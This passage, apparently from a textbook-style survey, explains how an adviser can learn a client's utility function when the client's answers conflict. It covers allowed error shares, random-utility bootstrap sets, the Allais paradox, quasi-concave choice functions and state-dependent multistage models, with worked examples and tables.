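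Neither repair handles accidental answers well. A client who presses the wrong button may choose a sure 10 over a 90 per cent chance of 100, and that one answer could use up the whole error budget. The adviser can instead require only that a share 1 − ε of the answers be right, without specifying which. In the example, if one of the two answers may be wrong, the worst-case utility of a sure 50 falls to 0.5.

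The set is now a union of pieces, one for each choice of which answers are wrong, and it is usually not convex. With 20 answers of which two may be wrong, there are 190 pieces, and the adviser can write the dual constraints once for each piece in a single linear program. With 50 answers of which five may be wrong, there are about 2.1 million pieces, and the adviser needs a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each answer.

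*Learning Preferences Under Noise and Loss Aversion* (Bertsimas and O'Hair, 2013) introduced the idea of allowing a share of the answers to be wrong. Unlike most work on PRO, it models loss aversion through the criterion for choosing an option rather than through a kink in the utility function. The criterion is conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen share of the worst cases and lies between the worst case and the average over all cases.

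Suppose λ is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 1.6, and the client must choose between the earlier bets A (gain 100 or lose 50) and B (gain 50 or lose 15). Over the worst tenth of the range, the average λ is 1.57, so A is worth 10.75 and B 13.2. Over the whole range, A is worth 17.5 and B 15.25. The recommendation switches from B to A when the adviser averages over more than the worst 57 per cent of the range. Averaging in this way is less pessimistic than using only the worst case, but it requires probabilities for the utility functions.

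### When tastes really vary

Some people give different answers because they want different things at different times. Hu and colleagues represent such a person with a random utility function, and replace the set of possible utility functions with a set of possible probability distributions over them.

Their example is Hannah, the shopper from an earlier section who wavers between two jackets. If p is the probability of the taste that favours jacket A, the average utility of A is

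$$0.9p+0.4(1-p)\ =\ 0.4+0.5p$$

Jacket B is worth 0.5 under both tastes. As before, an adviser who knows nothing about p recommends B, and one who knows that p is at least 0.5 recommends A. Knowing that p is above 0.2 is enough to recommend A.

The basic model can't use the fact that Hannah sometimes prefers A and sometimes B. If the adviser records both answers as strict preferences, the set is empty. If the adviser records them as "at least as good", the set contains only functions that rate the jackets as equally good, which excludes both of Hannah's actual tastes.

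Averaging requires a common scale for the two tastes. At p = 0.5, A is better on average, but it would be worse if a unit of utility under the second taste counted for more than four times as much as one under the first.

The average also makes the computation simpler. Suppose every possible utility function is piecewise linear with the same breakpoints, and let V_i be the random amount by which utility rises over segment i. If f_i(x) is the fraction of segment i that lies below the outcome x, then

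$$E[u(x)]\ =\ \sum_i E[V_i]\,f_i(x)$$

Only the average increments matter. A client who wavers widely around a known average gets the same recommendation as one who always has the average function. The adviser is still unsure of the average, which they have to estimate from a limited number of observations.

### Estimating the average taste

Hu and colleagues describe two ways to turn observations into an ambiguity set. The ellipsoidal set contains every vector of average increments μ that is close enough to the sample average V̄:

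$$(\mu-\bar V)^{\top}S^{-1}(\mu-\bar V)\ \le\ \gamma$$

Here S is the sample covariance matrix, so the set extends further in directions where the observations vary more. (The last increment is left out because the increments add up to 1.) Hu and colleagues prove that, when the sample is large enough, a suitable γ makes the set contain the true average with a given probability. But their formula gives very large values of γ. In an example with 50 observations and 75 per cent confidence, γ is 70, so the ellipsoid extends more than eight standard deviations from the sample average. In their tests, the guaranteed utility would have been 0 with a set of the recommended size.

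They therefore prefer the bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data. A computer draws N observations at random from the original N, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. It does this thousands of times, keeps the share of averages closest to the centre after adjusting for their spread, and draws the smallest flat-sided region around them.

Suppose Hannah has bought ten jackets, and seven of them fit the taste that favours A. If a computer resamples these ten purchases many times, the share that fits this taste is between 0.5 and 0.9 in about 92 per cent of the samples. With this simplest version of the bootstrap, the adviser would take p to be at least 0.5, which guarantees A a utility of at least 0.65.

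The bootstrap region has flat sides, so the adviser can find the best decision with a mixed-integer linear program, which has one yes-or-no variable for each segment. If all the possible functions are concave, the utility part of the program doesn't need these variables.

Hu and colleagues compared the bootstrap method with relying on the sample average. Their simulated decision maker had to divide a fixed total among three attributes, and the utility function had 15 increments. With 20 observations, decisions based on the sample average had an average true utility of 0.40, while the bootstrap method reached 0.63 at its best setting. With 200 observations, the figures were 0.58 and 0.67, so guarding against error in the average helps most when there are few observations. An adviser might gain slightly less, because the test used the true distribution to find the best setting and an adviser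 wouldn't know that distribution. A confidence level of about 80 per cent worked well.

The method requires a lot of information from each client because every observation is a complete utility function. Collecting 20 observations takes 20 interviews that each cover the whole curve.

Their case study uses sales data instead of interviews. A car manufacturer has 200 million dollars to spend on some of ten projects, such as an engine upgrade, a driving-assistance system or a digital sales network. The projects change eight attributes of its cars, including price, fuel consumption, acceleration and comfort. For each month of 2013 and 2014, Hu and colleagues fitted a utility function to the market shares of major brands in the United States, using a model in which brands with higher utility sell more. This gave 24 functions, from which they built bootstrap sets at confidence levels between 70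 and 90 per cent. The program finds the affordable combination of projects with the highest worst-case average utility.

The case study shows how a firm could apply the method without questioning anyone, but the randomness now represents month-to-month changes in the tastes of the whole market, which Hu and colleagues treat as one customer. Each month's function doesn't show differences between buyers, and a seasonal discount can look like a change of taste. The bootstrap also assumes independent observations, although tastes in consecutive months are probably related.

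### The Allais paradox

Some conflicts persist even when the client is careful and consistent over time. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that many people make in a way that expected utility theory forbids. In a common version, the first choice is between these options:

- 1 million for certain;
- 5 million with probability 0.10, 1 million with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01.

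The second choice is between an 11 per cent chance of 1 million and a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the sure million in the first case and the chance of 5 million in the second. With u(0) = 0 and u(5 million) = 1, these answers require

$$0.11\,u(1\text{ million})>0.10\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.11\,u(1\text{ million})<0.10$$

No utility function of any shape satisfies both.

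The linear program for detecting contradictions can miss this one. If the adviser records each answer as "at least as good", the smallest total error is 0, because a function with u(1 million) = 10/11 gives the two options in each pair equal expected utility. The adviser then seems to have learned the exact utility of a million, and would recommend a 92 per cent chance of 5 million over a sure million to a client who may care a great deal about certainty. To expose the conflict, the adviser can improve the rejected gamble slightly, for example by raising its chance of 5 million to 11 per cent and lowering its chance of 1 million to 88 per cent. If the client still takes the sure million, the total error is above 0.

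An adviser could continue by loosening the constraints, but that would treat a settled preference as a mistake. Cumulative prospect theory can describe the pattern through probability weights. Wu and colleagues instead replace the utility function with a choice function φ, which assigns a value directly to each option.

### Robust choice functions

Wu and colleagues make two main assumptions about φ. It never falls when an option pays more in some scenario, and it is quasi-concave:

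$$\phi(\alpha X+(1-\alpha)Y)\ \ge\ \min\{\phi(X),\phi(Y)\}\qquad\text{for } 0\le\alpha\le1$$

The mixture here is a portfolio with a share α in X and the rest in Y, not a lottery that yields one or the other. Quasi-concavity therefore means that diversifying is never worse for the client than both X and Y.

Such functions can produce the Allais pattern. For example, let φ be the lower of an option's certainty equivalents under the utility functions √x and −exp(−2.5x), with x in millions. Both utility functions are concave, so φ is quasi-concave.

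| Option | Under √x | Under −exp(−2.5x) | Value φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million for certain | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10% of 5 million, 89% of 1 million | 1,240,000 | 995,000 | 995,000 |
| 11% of 1 million | 12,100 | 42,600 | 12,100 |
| 10% of 5 million | 50,000 | 42,100 | 42,100 |

The sure million beats the first gamble, and the 10 per cent chance of 5 million beats the 11 per cent chance of 1 million.

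The robust choice function gives each option the lowest value it has under all the φ that fit the client's answers. Wu and colleagues also limit how fast φ can change with the payoffs, and fix its value at one option. In a second version, they assume law invariance, meaning that only the probabilities of the payoffs matter, not the scenarios in which they occur.

Suppose the client finds a bet that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails at least as good as a sure 30. By law invariance, the same bet on tails is equally good. A portfolio with 80 per cent in the heads bet and 20 per cent in the tails bet pays 80 or 20, and quasi-concavity implies that it is also at least as good as a sure 30. Under expected utility theory, a 25 per cent chance of 100 would also be at least as good as a 50 per cent chance of 30. Without the independence axiom, the adviser can't draw this conclusion, and so learns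 less about other choices from each answer.

The computation is harder because an average of two quasi-concave functions may not be quasi-concave, so the set of possible functions is not convex. Wu and colleagues get around this by ranking all the options that appear in the client's answers, starting with the one they take to be the best. At each step, they use linear programs to find the lowest possible value of each remaining option, given the options already ranked. The option with the highest result is ranked next. With K comparisons, this takes on the order of K² linear programs. Once the ranking is complete, the adviser can find the best new portfolio by bisection.

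In a test with 20 business units, 20 scenarios and 50 comparisons, this method took 26 minutes on average, while a mixed-integer program took almost nine hours. The method doesn't work when a share of the answers is allowed to be wrong, because a limit on the number of errors links all the options, so they can't be ranked one at a time.

Wu and colleagues also tested the recommendations, using returns on 212 assets. With law invariance, fewer than ten comparisons were often enough to bring the recommended portfolio close to the simulated client's true optimum. But this client ranked options by the certainty equivalent of a single utility function, which gives the same ranking as expected utility. The test therefore shows that the more general model works for a client who follows expected utility, but it does not show whether the model improves advice for someone with Allais preferences.

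### A test on security spending

The 2018 study *Preference Elicitation and Robust Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions* used an earlier version of this approach to divide a public budget of 400 million dollars among ten US cities to reduce losses from terrorism. The losses covered property, deaths, air departures and bridge traffic. A simulated government department made five comparisons, and the study compared the robust plan with one that minimised the expected loss.

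| | Minimum expected loss | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss (million dollars) | 112.1 | 116.2 |
| Variance | 1,404 | 1,083 |
| Mean of the worst 10% of losses | 177.3 | 174.3 |
| Mean of the worst 5% of losses | 183.8 | 180.9 |

The two plans are almost identical, except that the robust plan moves about 16 million dollars from protecting bridge traffic in Seattle to protecting property in New York. This raises the average loss by 4 million and lowers the average of the worst losses by about 3 million. Second-order stochastic dominance also covers the preferences of risk-neutral people, who prefer the plan with the lower average loss, so the study's conclusion that the robust plan is better in this sense cannot be right.

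Quasi-concavity also excludes many of the people with S-shaped utility functions described earlier. Suppose a client prefers an even chance of losing 100 to a sure loss of 50. One bet loses 100 if a coin lands heads, and another loses 100 if the same coin lands tails. A portfolio with half in each is certain to lose 50, so the client prefers either bet to the portfolio, which quasi-concavity forbids. Wu and colleagues' model can therefore describe people who value certainty more than expected utility theory allows, but not people who take risks to avoid a sure loss.

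### Preferences that change with events

Preferences may change for a visible reason. Liu and colleagues give the example of wearing a face mask, which people valued much more in 2020 than in normal times. An investor who has lived through hard times may become more risk-averse, and people's enjoyment of what they consume can depend on what they are used to.

In the multistage model, the adviser plans a series of decisions, and the client's total utility is the sum of the utilities at each stage. The ambiguity set for a stage can depend on everything that happened before that stage, but not on the stage's own outcome. The client's answers need only be consistent within each state, so an adviser can keep two conflicting answers if the client gave one before a market crash and the other after it.

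The adviser could choose the worst utility functions for the whole plan in advance, or look for the worst function again at each stage, and these methods can give different recommendations. Suppose a coin toss determines the client's options. After heads, the client chooses between a sure 60 and a 75 per cent chance of 100, and after tails, between a sure 30 and a 44 per cent chance of 100. The adviser knows that the client has one of two utility functions. One gives 30 a utility of 0.4 and 60 a utility of 0.8, and the other gives them 0.5 and 0.72.

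| Plan after heads / after tails | Same function after either result | Function may differ |
|---|---|---|
| sure 60 / sure 30 | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| gamble / gamble | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| sure 60 / gamble | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| gamble / sure 30 | 0.575 | 0.575 |

If the client has the same utility function after heads and tails, the best plan before the toss is to take the sure sum in both cases. The function that gives a sure 30 a low utility gives a sure 60 a high one, so the two choices can't both have their worst case. After the toss, only one choice remains, and its worst case is lower than the gamble's: 0.72 against 0.75 for the sure 60, and 0.40 against 0.44 for the sure 30. An adviser who recalculates then will switch to the gamble whichever way the coin falls.

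A plan is time consistent if the adviser still has reason to follow it at every later stage. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds, under some continuity conditions, if the ambiguity set allows a different function in each state. For two stages with payoffs Z₁ and Z₂, where ξ₁ is what happens in the first, the worst case then splits into separate problems:

$$\inf_{u_1,u_2}E[u_1(Z_1)+u_2(Z_2,\xi_1)]=\inf_{u_1}E\Big[u_1(Z_1)+\inf_{u_2\in U_2(\xi_1)}E[u_2(Z_2)\mid\xi_1]\Big]$$

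Liu and colleagues call this property rectangularity. It lets the adviser solve the last stage first and work backwards. Without it, the adviser has to put every possible course of events into one mixed-integer program. In their tests on investment and consumption, they found the state-dependent model superior overall when they solved it stage by stage.

In the coin example, letting the function differ between heads and tails makes the two gambles the best plan both before and after the toss. But if a coin toss can't change the client's tastes, the set includes impossible combinations of functions. Guarding against these makes the plan consistent but lowers the guarantee from 0.600 to 0.595. State-dependent sets make more sense when the event could plausibly change the client's tastes, as a large loss could.

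### Mistake, mood or a different kind of preference

Suppose an adviser asks a risk-averse client 20 times to choose between a sure 50 and a 60 per cent chance of 100, and the client takes the sure 50 in 14 of them. The client must now choose between a sure 50 and a 58 per cent chance of 100.

If the adviser treats up to 30 per cent of the answers as slips, the client has one true utility function, with u(50) at least 0.6, so the sure 50 is better. If the client's tastes really vary, u(50) is at least 0.6 on only 70 per cent of occasions and may be as low as 0.5 on the others. The average of u(50) could then be as low as 0.57, so the adviser recommends the gamble. The adviser can't tell from the answers alone which recommendation is right.

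The adviser can learn more by repeating questions and by showing the client the conflict.

| Explanation | Same question again | Client's likely reaction to the conflict | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | answers vary, mostly near indifference | withdraws an answer | error margin or share of wrong answers |
| Varying taste | answers vary, even on easy questions | says that it depends on the day | random utility |
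| Changed circumstances | answers differ before and after an event | points to the event | state-dependent sets |
| Not expected utility | answers stay the same | stands by both answers | choice function or probability weights |

These signs are not conclusive. A client may withdraw an answer only because the adviser seems to expect it, and a client who keeps both answers may not have understood the explanation. The pattern of conflicts across many questions is harder for the adviser to influence. If nearly all the conflicts involve a sure option, as in the first Allais choice, carelessness is probably not the cause, because careless mistakes would also appear in choices between two gambles.
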